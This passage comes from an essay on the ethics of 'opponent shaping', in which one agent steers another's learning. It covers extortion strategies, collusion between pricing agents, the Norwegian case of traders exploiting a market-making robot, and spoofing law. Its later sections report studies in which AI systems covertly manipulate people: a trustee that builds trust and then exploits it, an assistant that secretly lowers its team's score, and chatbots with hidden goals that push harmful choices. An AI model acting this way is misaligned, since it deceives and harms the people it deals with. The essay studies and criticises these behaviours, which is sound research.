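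In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He has probably done the right thing overall, and he has helped her carry out her own decision, but it seems honest help would have been better. One explanation is that he undermined her autonomy temporarily to protect it in the long run. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator who helps someone reach a goal still imposes an end on them, because the person is no longer free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

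Other philosophers are less critical of manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that it is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. If Buss and Cohen are right, much manipulation needs no excuse, but it doesn't follow that a benefit is enough to excuse the rest.

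Patricia Greenspan's view may be more useful for agents that play different roles. She holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties. If so, a rival bidder might be free to steer your agent in ways that would be wrong for a service you hired to advise it.

The assumption that steering can't wrong those it benefits is more plausible for a naive learner, which has no autonomy to undermine, than for its owner. Suppose a shopper's agent learns only from prices. A large store steers it with early discounts until it buys everything there, and the shopper saves money. If the shopper would rather have paid a little more to keep a local shop open, the store has benefited them by the agent's measure but taken away a choice they cared about. The agent's designer is partly to blame for leaving that preference out, but the savings alone don't justify what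 the store did.

Most shapers also differ from Irving in that they aren't trying to help. A selfish shaper like the one in the stag hunt can give help as valuable as any other, but the help lasts only while the two players' interests coincide.

### People outside the game

Even if steering benefits both players and wrongs neither, it may harm other people. Suppose two stores' pricing agents are in a price war and steer each other into charging more. The agents have escaped a prisoner's dilemma, but the stores' customers now pay higher prices.

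*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion and explains that the usual legal ideas may not fit it. It can be hard to say that a simple trading program intended to collude, and the line between tacit and explicit collusion may blur when agents communicate differently from humans. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperative AI, says there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. Any distinction has to consider who is harmed, and the defence covers only the two players.

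### If everyone steered

One way to test a practice is to ask what would happen if everyone adopted it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* calls this universalisation and cites research in which considering the question led language-model agents to more sustainable outcomes.

When both agents shape each other, the outcome depends on the method and the game. Two LOLA agents in the tandem game both end up worse off than two naive learners, and two extorters in the prisoner's dilemma soon earn nothing from each other, but two M-FOS agents cooperate. The foundation's article on M-FOS cites an estimate that extortion could spread to only about 40% of a human population, because extorters defect against each other. It puts the corresponding figure for M-FOS at zero and concludes that a world full of M-FOS agents would be as cooperative as possible.

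Commitment has a similar problem. If the first player to commit gets the better outcome, every player has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it knows much about the others. *Back-fire Risks* calls this the commitment race problem. In chicken, both drivers can end up committed to going straight.

Larger groups can also be harder to coordinate. Souly and colleagues tested several shapers in games where cooperation is rewarded only if enough players take part. In the three-player versions, two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting. They failed to coordinate when there were more players or more shapers, and adding shapers did not raise the total reward.

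How agents come to cooperate matters too. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated only in groups that included naive learners, whose presence the researchers call "essential" for full cooperation. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in such groups, because when everyone always defects, the learning-aware agents can gain by switching to extorting the naive learners.

A world in which everyone shapes has no naive learners left to practise on, which looks like a serious failure of the test, but designers can use disposable naive learners for training. Each of the agents of Weis and colleagues could both steer and be steered, which suggests another answer. A practice in which everyone has both roles is much easier to defend than one that needs a permanent class of victims.

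Tit-for-tat therefore passes the test, because it works well when everyone uses it, but extortion fails. But imagining that everyone steers leaves out the people with the strongest complaint, those who can't steer back. "Model-Free Opponent Shaping" warns that if the only protection against extortion is a more capable algorithm, the rising cost of computing could widen existing inequalities in access to AI.

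### A balance of threats

A critic might say that cooperation between shapers is only a truce. Each side cooperates because it has learned what happens when it doesn't, and the truce may end when one side gets stronger. The foundation's article says this is possible, since a more advanced version of M-FOS trained against M-FOS agents could plausibly learn to exploit them.

Defenders can reply that human cooperation also depends on the power to retaliate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* observes that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. Two companies that sign a contract can rely on each other because each has exposed itself to punishment if it breaks the agreement. *Back-fire Risks* notes that social norms can't function unless somebody can sanction those who break them.

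This reply answers the general complaint that threats are involved. But a contract binds both sides to terms they have accepted, and a court enforces it, whereas an extorter sets the terms alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. It also matters what a threat protects, since tit-for-tat punishes defection while offering equal terms, but an extorter uses the same punishment to protect a larger share for itself.

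People also often treat others decently even when they have nothing to fear from them. Some trained agents, such as the Advantage Alignment agents, similarly cooperate with partners that never retaliate, but others extort any learner that lets them. Mutual threats can prevent conflict between equals, but they don't protect a learner that can't threaten anyone.

### One algorithm, two purposes

In the experiments that the foundation's article describes, the M-FOS algorithm extorted its co-players when it maximised its own reward. When the researchers had it maximise the average reward of all the players instead, it steered every co-player they tested into mutual cooperation. This makes shaping a dual-use technology, one that people can use for good or harm, as Khan and colleagues say in their ethics statement.

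This suggests judging a shaper by its objective, but a selfish objective can have good results, as in the stag hunt, and a generous-sounding one can have bad results. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. A shaper that maximises the average reward would rather have one player exploit the other in every round, because the total is then 3 points instead of 2.

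Judging how the gains are divided would catch this case, but it would miss differences that appear only when the game changes. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a shaper with a bonus for mutual cooperation, and it helped its target, while a shaper trained without the bonus exploited its target. If the first shaper cooperates only because the bonus makes cooperation the most rewarding choice, it would have no incentive to keep cooperating in a game without the bonus.

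If we judged only the algorithm, we would have to approve of both shapers or condemn both. We can still judge whether each trained agent keeps reciprocating or exploits the cooperation it has built up.

The most important consideration depends on who is judging. Developers deciding whether to release a shaper should look first at its objective, because they control it and it will guide what the shaper learns to do in new games. Someone deciding whether a learner's owner has a complaint should look at how the gains were divided and how the shaper got its share.

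### Warnings from cooperative AI researchers

Researchers who want AI systems to cooperate have repeatedly warned that the skills involved carry risks. An agent that understands its partner can find a deal that suits both, but it can also find the partner's weaknesses. An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines coercion as trying to get something from someone through threats or force.

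The paper nevertheless hypothesizes that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. One argument is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. That argument is weakest when an agent steers a naive learner, because only one side has gained the skill.

*Back-fire Risks* lists opponent shaping as a dual-use skill and gives the same warning about essentially every ability to influence others, including influence over what they learn. An AI system with bad goals would be much more dangerous if it had strong abilities of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore favours what it calls differential progress. It wants to fund research on skills that make people better off in a wide range of situations, ahead of skills equally useful for deception or coercion. Shaping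 is hard to place in either group because its effects vary so much with the objective and the partner.

The foundation's article on M-FOS draws more practical conclusions. It says that the method's success shows naive learners and LOLA to be unsafe for use in the real world, and argues that researchers should disclose such weaknesses as security experts do. It suggests several defences:

- training learners against M-FOS so that they become harder to extort
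- detecting extortion and punishing it, or refusing to play on
- reporting exploitative agents to a trusted enforcement body
- adopting M-FOS more widely, so that fewer agents are easy to exploit

Most of these would give learners some of the bargaining power they lack. The last could also expose the remaining naive learners to more agents able to exploit them.

Researchers are also trying to measure the risk. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists coerciveness and exploitability among the properties to test, without claiming that either is always bad. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University a grant to develop measures of AI systems' coercive abilities. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that agents may cooperate only because they are bad at strategy, so counting how often they cooperate could mislead by giving a perfect score to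 an exploited learner that cooperates in every round.

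## Secrecy, misleading signals and consent

Exploiting a naive learner seems wrong partly because the learner doesn't know what its partner is planning. The partner can reply that it hid nothing, because all its moves were visible. Two Norwegian day traders made much the same argument in court after steering a trading robot. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012 by three votes to two.

### Two traders and a robot

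The traders were Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. They didn't know each other, but each found the same weakness in a robot belonging to Timber Hill, an automated trading firm. Judge Webster, writing for the majority in Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how they used it.

The robot was a market maker. It offered to buy and to sell certain shares all day, and earned the difference between its lower buying price and its higher selling price. After each trade it moved both prices automatically, however few shares had changed hands. The traders worked in three phases:

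1. They bought a large block of shares at the robot's normal selling price.
2. They made a series of small purchases, each of which led the robot to raise its prices again.
3. They sold all the shares back to the robot at the higher price. The robot lowered its prices as it bought, so the last shares earned them less than the first.

Suppose the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then 10 shares each at 101, 102, 103 and 104. The robot now buys at 104. The trader sells it half of the 1,040 shares at that price and the other half at 103, and makes a profit of 3,540 kroner. Without the small purchases, the robot would have bought back half of the 1,000 shares at 100 and the other half at 99, and the trader would have lost 500 kroner.

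The traders also did the reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back. Both versions required shares that few other people were trading, and the traders had to finish within minutes, before anyone else disturbed the pattern.

Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 episodes between November 2007 and March 2008, and Larsen with 30. Before commission, Veiby gained 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442, so each averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per episode. In 2010 the Oslo District Court gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and confiscated part of their gains. An appeal court acquitted both in 2011. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012.

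Timber Hill's robot wasn't a learner in the full sense, because its rule for moving prices stayed the same. Like Amazon with Project Nessie, the traders predicted a response without changing how the robot would respond in future. But each purchase did change the robot's prices, much as each round changes the running totals of a mean-based learner. In both cases, a player shifts a stored number with moves that lose little, then profits from the new value.

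### False signals or real trades

The prosecution argued that the traders had wanted to move the price, not to own the shares, so their purchases falsely signalled an interest in the shares and disturbed the way the market sets prices.

The defence answered that the traders had given no false information and had not used financial power to force the price. It argued that they had even helped the market by removing an inefficient participant.

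Norwegian law banned trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an abnormal or artificial price. All five judges found that the traders' conduct fell within the wording of both bans. Webster accepted that much share trading aims only to profit from short-term price swings, and that this is lawful. But these traders had made their small purchases to create the swing. The ban covered the trades even though they were real and the traders sometimes lost money on them.

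Two expert witnesses told the court that a rational observer would have seen through the pattern, because a genuine buyer takes all the shares on offer at the lowest price before paying more. Larsen and Veiby paid the higher price while some of the cheaper shares were still available. Webster replied that it would take a trained eye to notice this, partly because other participants couldn't see that one person was behind all the trades.

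### Why the court acquitted

The law exempted trades that had a legitimate reason and followed a practice accepted by the financial regulator. The regulator had not accepted this practice, so the majority relied instead on an unwritten principle of Norwegian criminal law, which exempts conduct that the wording of a law covers but that lawmakers did not mean to punish.

Webster gave two examples of such conduct in share trading. An investor who wants a large number of shares may place many small orders to conceal the total. An admired investor may buy shares expecting others to follow, then sell once those followers have pushed the price up. Both arguably mislead the market, but prosecutors don't charge people for either.

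The majority found some reasons to punish Larsen and Veiby. They had clearly intended to manipulate the price, they had no worthy purpose, and the regulations specifically mention quick price changes that later reverse as a warning sign. But the majority found stronger reasons on the other side:

- The experts and many market participants regarded the conduct as generally accepted.
- The traders had acted openly and had given no false information.
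- They were small players who could do little harm to the market as a whole.
- Their trades had exposed an inefficiency, and Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in that way.
- A firm that programs a robot may reasonably decide to tolerate some losses to clever opponents, because a better program could cost more than it saves.

Webster added that it would be troubling to use criminal law to limit how other investors adapt to a pre-programmed trading pattern. Even so, she reached her conclusion "with doubt".

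Judge Tønder, in dissent, saw no legitimate reason for creating an artificial price just to profit from it. If the traders had wanted to expose a weakness, they could have reported it to the regulator, but they exploited it repeatedly for months. Tønder also rejected the idea that they had merely beaten a poor trader. A person who traded like the robot would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot couldn't correct itself and would keep losing until the people responsible for it discovered the fault.

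That is the dissent's most important point for naive learners. Unlike the robot, they can change their policies, but someone else still has to notice that a partner is steering those changes.

The majority's point about cost is strongest when the owner understands the risk. Timber Hill could not compare its losses with the price of a better program until it knew about the weakness.

### Orders that a trader means to cancel

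The prosecution's complaint about false signals better fits spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to let them go through. For example, a trader who wants to sell shares at a good price first places large buy orders to make demand look strong. When other traders respond by raising their bids, the spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders.

Larsen and Veiby, by contrast, paid for every share they ordered, and could have been left with shares they couldn't sell for what they had paid. Spoofers take a much smaller risk, since they try to cancel their orders before anyone accepts them. A spoofer's order comes closer to a lie because it is an offer the spoofer hopes nobody will accept.

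US law has a specific offence of spoofing. Guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission quotes the definition as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors and regulators must always prove that intent, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*. Cancelling an order doesn't prove it, because traders often cancel for ordinary reasons, such as new information.

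The EU and the UK have no separate offence of spoofing. *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) explains that they treat it as market manipulation because it is likely to give a false impression of supply, demand or price. The EU's current Market Abuse Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) applies this standard to completed trades as well as orders. It expressly includes cancelled orders and algorithmic trading, and gives the example of orders that start or worsen a trend. A&O Shearman's *EC proposes MAR amendments on market manipulation indicators* reports that the European Commission has proposed updating its list of warning signs of manipulation to reflect algorithmic trading.

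Manipulation under EU law therefore depends mainly on the effect on the market, and the US offence on what the trader intended. On the wording of the EU regulation alone, a case like Larsen and Veiby's could still count as manipulation today. The regulation's exception for such trades again requires a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The Norwegian majority acquitted them on a principle of Norwegian criminal law, so courts elsewhere might decide differently.

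### When real trades deceive

In the US, the spoofing offence doesn't cover traders who mean their orders to go through. To charge these traders, prosecutors have to use broader laws against fraud and manipulation. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how hard it is to bring such cases when the trader has made no false statement. Some prosecutors have argued that the trading itself was an implicit misrepresentation.

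The CFTC lost one such case in 2018 against the trader Donald Wilson and his firm, DRW. It alleged that DRW had manipulated a price by making bids that never led to a trade. According to Shearman & Sterling, the CFTC admitted that other traders could have accepted the bids, and the court found that the bids reflected DRW's honest view of what the contracts were worth. WilmerHale's *Court Again Rejects a CFTC Manipulation Claim* (2018) quotes the judge's remark that it is "not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction".

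In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the fraud conviction of Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, although all his trades were real. His fund had paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if a dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before the option expired. In the early hours of 26 December 2017, when few people were trading, Phillips had a banker sell $725 million for rand in less than an hour, and told him to stop when the rate reached 12.499.

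The trial judge had told the jury that such trades are manipulative if the trader would not have made them at that time and in that way except to mislead others. They are not manipulative if the market is "fully aware of the terms of and purposes behind a transaction". The appeals court approved these instructions, and the US Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case, according to The Full FX's *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*.

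Larsen and Veiby resemble Phillips more than DRW. They made their small purchases only to move a price, and then profited from a larger position. But a US jury would also have to find that they meant to deceive somebody, and it is debatable whether triggering a program's automatic response deceives anybody. Whoever wrote the program presumably took purchases as a sign of demand, and these purchases didn't reflect any, but the program itself had no beliefs to falsify.

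### Would it still work if announced?

The instructions in Phillips's case suggest testing steering by asking whether the strategy would still work if the player announced it and its purpose. The philosopher Alan Strudler has proposed a similar idea, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that changing someone's behaviour is manipulation if the method works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" of events.

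With a naive learner, we have to decide who hears the announcement. The learner can't use it, so every strategy would still work if the shaper announced it to the learner alone. The useful question is what would happen if the learner's owner heard the announcement, believed it and could change the learner's policy in time. Applied this way, the test separates strategies that can look alike while the game is under way:

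- **Open commitment passes.** In the bargain over a shared job, the leader wants the follower to know the terms, so secrecy would only get in the leader's way.
- **Reciprocal shaping passes if the shaper keeps reciprocating.** The owner of a learner facing tit-for-tat could simply set the learner to cooperate from the start, and both sides would reach mutual cooperation sooner.
- **Shaping that ends in exploitation fails.** If the shaper announced the round in which it would start defecting, the owner would have the learner defect before then, and cooperation could unravel as it does when players know which round is the last.
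- **Extortion mostly passes.** An owner who knows that the extorter will take three times as much still does best by cooperating, if the extorter really can't change its policy. If it can, the owner may hold out for better terms.
- **The Up-then-Down scheme fails.** An informed owner would have the learner play Left while the leader plays Up, and Mid as soon as the leader switches to Down. Over 1,000 rounds, the leader would lose an average of 1 point a round instead of gaining 0.9.
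- **Faked payoffs fail.** If the follower admitted that its other job paid only 0.2, the leader would have no reason to offer it 0.9.

The follower could remove the deception from the last strategy by changing what it announces. It could say, "My other job pays 0.2, but I have bound myself to refuse anything below 0.9." If the leader believes this, its best response is still to offer 0.9. The follower turns down the same offers as before, but now relies on a threat instead of a false belief.

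Spoofing fails the test, because an order that the trader has promised to cancel gives no information about demand. Phillips's scheme is harder to judge. His trades might still have moved the exchange rate if he had announced why he was making them, but other traders could have waited for a better price, or the sellers of the option could have traded against him. Applying the test therefore requires predicting how people would respond if they were well informed, and in a large market that may be little more than a guess.

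In the Norwegian case, too, the answer depends on whether the traders' audience is the robot or Timber Hill's staff. The robot would have behaved the same way whatever the traders announced, but the staff would probably have changed the program, unless they thought a repair would cost more than the losses. If they had knowingly left the program alone, the strategy would have passed the test.

When the majority credited the traders with acting openly, it meant a weaker kind of openness. Anyone could see the trades, but the traders did not announce their purpose or identify themselves as the single buyer behind each series. Tønder doubted that "full openness" described this. A seller who gives goods away and later charges a high price is open in the same limited way, since buyers see each day's price but not the prices planned for later.

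### What the test misses

The test detects strategies that depend on ignorance, but it can't show whether the pressure or the terms are fair, so a strategy can pass and still be wrong. In the game of chicken, a driver who announces a commitment to going straight puts more pressure on the other driver. Extortion also depends on a threat that works in the open.

A strategy can also be acceptable even though it fails the test. Investors who split a large order into small ones depend on others not knowing how much they want. The Norwegian majority gave order splitting as an example of legitimate trading. In Phillips's case, the appeals court similarly treated "iceberg orders", which hide most of a large trade, as legitimate if the trader has no fraudulent intent. A poker player's bluff and a surprise product launch also fail the test but are acceptable.

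These secrets seem to differ from faked payoffs and the Up-then-Down scheme because people who trade shares or play poker expect such secrets and can keep their own. This explains the difference better than saying that the investor only protects information others could use against them, while the faker creates a false impression. A bluff also creates a false impression, and splitting an order arguably does too. If this explanation is right, the test can't settle these cases unless we also consider consent.

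### Consent by taking part

A boxer may jab at an opponent's body until the opponent learns to drop their guard, then punch at the head. This is opponent shaping, and it fails the disclosure test. But like a footballer's feint, it is fair, because both boxers accept such tactics as part of the sport and either can use them.

Defenders of steering could extend this to any competitive game, arguing that whoever enters an agent in a repeated game accepts that others will predict what it does and try to influence it. They are right about prediction, since an agent that acts in public can't reasonably expect its rivals to ignore its habits. Some influence is also unavoidable, because a learner can learn from everything a co-player does. But someone can accept that others will influence a learner without agreeing that they may teach it a policy designed to fail.

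A recent US case shows how far a lack of rules can protect someone who steers another agent. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million in 12 seconds from traders using automated bots on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Prosecutors said the brothers had exploited a software bug to lure the bots into a trap. On 16 November 2026, a year after a jury failed to agree, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and related charges. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She found the brothers had made no material misrepresentation.

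Clarke also noted that the transactions did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. But she said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally. Her description of Ethereum supports the claim that traders there should expect attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they consented to them, because there were no terms of use for them to agree to. Someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood may likewise know they could be robbed without consenting to it.

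Custom may be better evidence of consent, and the Norwegian majority gave weight to the experts' view that the market accepted what Larsen and Veiby did. Tønder found the experts' view unclear, since they might have been judging how little harm was done rather than the method. Even if brokers accepted the method, he thought, that couldn't be decisive while the regulator had not.

EU law sets out how a regulator can accept a practice that might otherwise count as manipulation. The regulator considers, among other things, how transparent the practice is and whether it lets other participants "react properly and in a timely manner". Approval for one market doesn't apply in another unless the regulator there also accepts the practice. The same caution makes sense for learning agents. Even if professional share traders accept that others will steer their robots, we can't infer that people who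 send an agent to buy groceries accept it too.

Consent to steering also can't be a product of that steering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulating people undermines the validity of their consent. If a seller's free goods have taught a buying agent to keep buying, the seller can't cite the agent's continued purchases as proof that its owner agreed to the later prices. The owner's original decision to enter the market might count as consent, but only to tactics the owner could have expected.

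The players also cannot consent for anyone else. During the Norwegian episodes, the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's products. Even if Timber Hill had accepted a risk, it could not have accepted it on the bank's behalf.

### Unequal players

A difference in skill doesn't by itself cancel consent. A chess grandmaster can beat a beginner fairly, and the judge in the DRW case made the same point about traders. If players could complain whenever an opponent understood the game better, there could be no fair competition.

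Agreeing to a fight doesn't mean agreeing to a hopeless one, which is why boxing has weight classes. Between learning agents, the inequality that matters is in their ability to notice steering and respond to it. A naive learner can only make its next update. It can't decline to continue, as a chess beginner can after seeing that they are losing, so its protection depends on an owner who is watching.

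Wealth is a poor guide to this ability. Timber Hill was a large firm, while Larsen and Veiby were trading from home. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprinted Financial Times story, describes them as "Robin Hood figures" to Norway's traders. Yet the two men had the advantage in the trading itself, because they understood the robot before Timber Hill understood them. The firm could still correct the imbalance, since it had engineers and records of every trade and could withdraw the robot at any time.

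Suppose the roles were reversed, and a large store steered the buying agents of 100,000 households into overpaying by 50 kroner each. The store would gain 5 million kroner, but few households would notice the loss, and no one would find it worthwhile to investigate. Most of the majority's reasons for acquitting would no longer apply. The steerer would not be a small player with little power to do harm, and the owners would not have made an informed decision that a better program cost too much. EU regulators must consider a similar difference when they decide whether to accept a market practice, because one of their criteria is how many retail investors take part.

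Unequal ability therefore weakens consent most when the stronger player knows that the other side can't see what is happening. One remedy is for the stronger player to go to the regulator, as Tønder suggested the traders should have done, but this would mean giving up a profitable discovery. A less demanding rule would let players use what they know about a learner but require them to stop, or to disclose the strategy, once the learner's owner asks. Larsen might not have welcomed even this rule. He told the Financial Times that the bank UBS once forgot to set a lower limit on one of its algorithms and called to ask him to reverse a trade, and that he declined.

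## When the learner being shaped is a person

When someone steers a trading robot, the firm that owns it has to complain. A person who is steered can complain directly, because they bear the loss themselves. A programmer can restore a damaged program from a saved copy, but nobody can do that for someone who has learned a harmful habit.

People can also think about why a partner is behaving as it does. Someone whose partner suddenly becomes generous may wonder what the partner wants, and may trust the generosity less. A shaper that works by keeping people from asking that question undermines their deliberation, which a naive learner doesn't have. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call damage to a person's reasoning "process harm" and hold that manipulation always causes it. They distinguish it from "outcome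 harm", which occurs only if the manipulation works and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person.

However, people's ability to ask questions may also make them harder to steer. A naive learner can't become suspicious or refuse a bad deal on principle. If people usually can, they are less helpless than the learners in earlier experiments, and shaping how they learn takes less unfair advantage of them.

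### Practising on a model of people

M-FOS learns to shape by watching a co-player learn many thousands of times, which would be far too slow with people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, solved this problem by practising on an imitation:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a neural network, the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
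2. They froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary's reward covered the whole task, so it could accept a loss early on for a larger gain later.
3. They tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model tracked each person's choices and gave the adversary an estimate of what that person had learned.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157, who chose the target 70% of the time on average.

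The adversary did this by hiding the other square's rewards, placing them there when the person was unlikely to choose it. Someone with a 90% chance of choosing the target will miss a reward on the other square nine times out of ten. Every reward people saw was real, but those rewards misled them about the two squares. The data-poisoning attacker who used only true labels did much the same.

People did not learn like a textbook algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learners, which it steered to the target 73% of the time. When the same adversary was used against the model of human choices, its success rate was only 58%. Shaping may therefore work poorly if it relies on people following a standard update rule, but it can work well if it is fitted to records of their behaviour. Many online stores and games already have such records.

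The second task tested attention more than learning. People saw 350 shapes, one at a time, and had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The learner model for this task was built with data from 770 people. The adversary could choose only the order of the shapes and did not see how anyone responded. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to slip. The 139 people given this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

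### One method, two trustees

The third task was the closest to opponent shaping, because the adversary was one of the players. In each of ten rounds, a person playing the investor received 20 units and could send some or all of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee then chose how much to send back.

Dezfouli and colleagues used data from 232 people, whose trustee had repaid at random, to train two adversaries to play the trustee. They trained one to earn as much as possible for itself over the ten rounds, and the other to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They tested the selfish trustee on 209 people and the fair one on 155.

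The selfish trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply to exploit the trust it had built, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair trustee or the random one. The fair trustee repaid more, and people invested more as the game went on. The gap between the players' earnings was smallest with the fair trustee.

When someone invested very little, both adversaries made large early repayments to encourage larger investments. The fair trustee needed those investments because it couldn't equalise earnings without them. An investor who sends 4 of their 20 units keeps 16, while the trustee receives only 12 even if it repays nothing. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving each with 20. If the investor sends everything, each can end up with 30.

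The disclosure test separates the two. An investor who knew that the selfish trustee would stop repaying would invest less as that point approached, whereas one who knew the fair trustee's plan would have more reason to invest. But the fair trustee's goal doesn't guarantee the investor a good result. If an investor sends 5 units every round and gets nothing back, both players earn 15 units per round. That would be a perfect score under the fair objective, although the investor could have had 20 by sending nothing.

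In a news release from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, Dezfouli described the research as theoretical but called its implications "potentially quite staggering". Participants in the experiments received only 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward or unit they earned. People might be more careful with their savings, but they might also be less attentive in everyday life than in an experiment.

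### Later experiments

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) have since produced nearly the same bias in the two-square task with a simpler method. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a program they wrote by hand for a competition with 3,521 participants. The program rewarded the target option in a regular pattern, at first on every second click, then on every third, and so on. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. The 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry. A designer with a good idea of what attracts people therefore doesn't need a trained network to steer them.

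This study also gives a clearer picture of what the steering cost. People who faced the program collected about 25 rewards, as many as they could have expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Steering thus left people no worse off than guessing, but it probably kept them from finding rewards they would have found by exploring. (More attentive people may also have both explored more and earned more.)

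The AI assistant in *Learning to Lie* (2025), a study of people working in teams, is closer to the selfish trustee. It behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for the next fifteen. With 13 teams, it planned its attack using a model of team behaviour learned from data, and their scores fell significantly below the level projected from the first ten rounds. With another 12 teams, it used a model from cognitive theory, and the fall was not statistically significant. As with the Q-learning adversary, the model fitted to data gave the better attack, though 25 teams is a small sample.

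More recent studies have mostly tested chatbots, which influence people by what they say instead of by choosing their rewards. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with a chatbot's help. Some chatbots had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, about 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option with these chatbots, compared with 12.8% with a neutral one. In financial decisions, about 60% shifted, compared with a neutral figure that the paper gives as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another. Giving the chatbot a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

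Most people in the study found the manipulative chatbots helpful, including 87% of those who discussed financial decisions with the version that had no list of tactics. Only 13% of that group mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though the researchers did not ask about this directly. Being able to question a partner's motives protects people only if something prompts them to do it.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and told another not to deceive people. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, and did not differ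 significantly from each other. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Counting suspicious phrases may therefore be a poor way to tell whether a system is steering people. But the study also counted honest persuasion as success, so we can't treat every change of mind as manipulation.

None of these experiments repeated the trust game, so the contrast between the selfish and the fair trustee still comes from one study. The chatbot experiments also didn't train a system on how people learn over many rounds. They show that AI systems can influence people's decisions, but they don't measure how much a shaper could gain by planning around someone's learning for months.

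### People who refuse bad terms

A selfish trustee succeeds only until people notice that it has stopped repaying. An extorter can keep behaving the same way, because people earn more by accepting its unequal terms than by refusing them. If people were naive learners, they should gradually give in to it.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this with 60 students, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know what kind of opponent they had or how long the game would last. Half faced an extorter. Its stronger version took three times its partner's share of the gain over mutual defection, like the factor-3 extorter described earlier. The other half faced a generous program, which also made cooperation the best reply but was designed never to earn more than its partner.

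| | Against extorters | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over the whole game | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| People who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |
| People who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |

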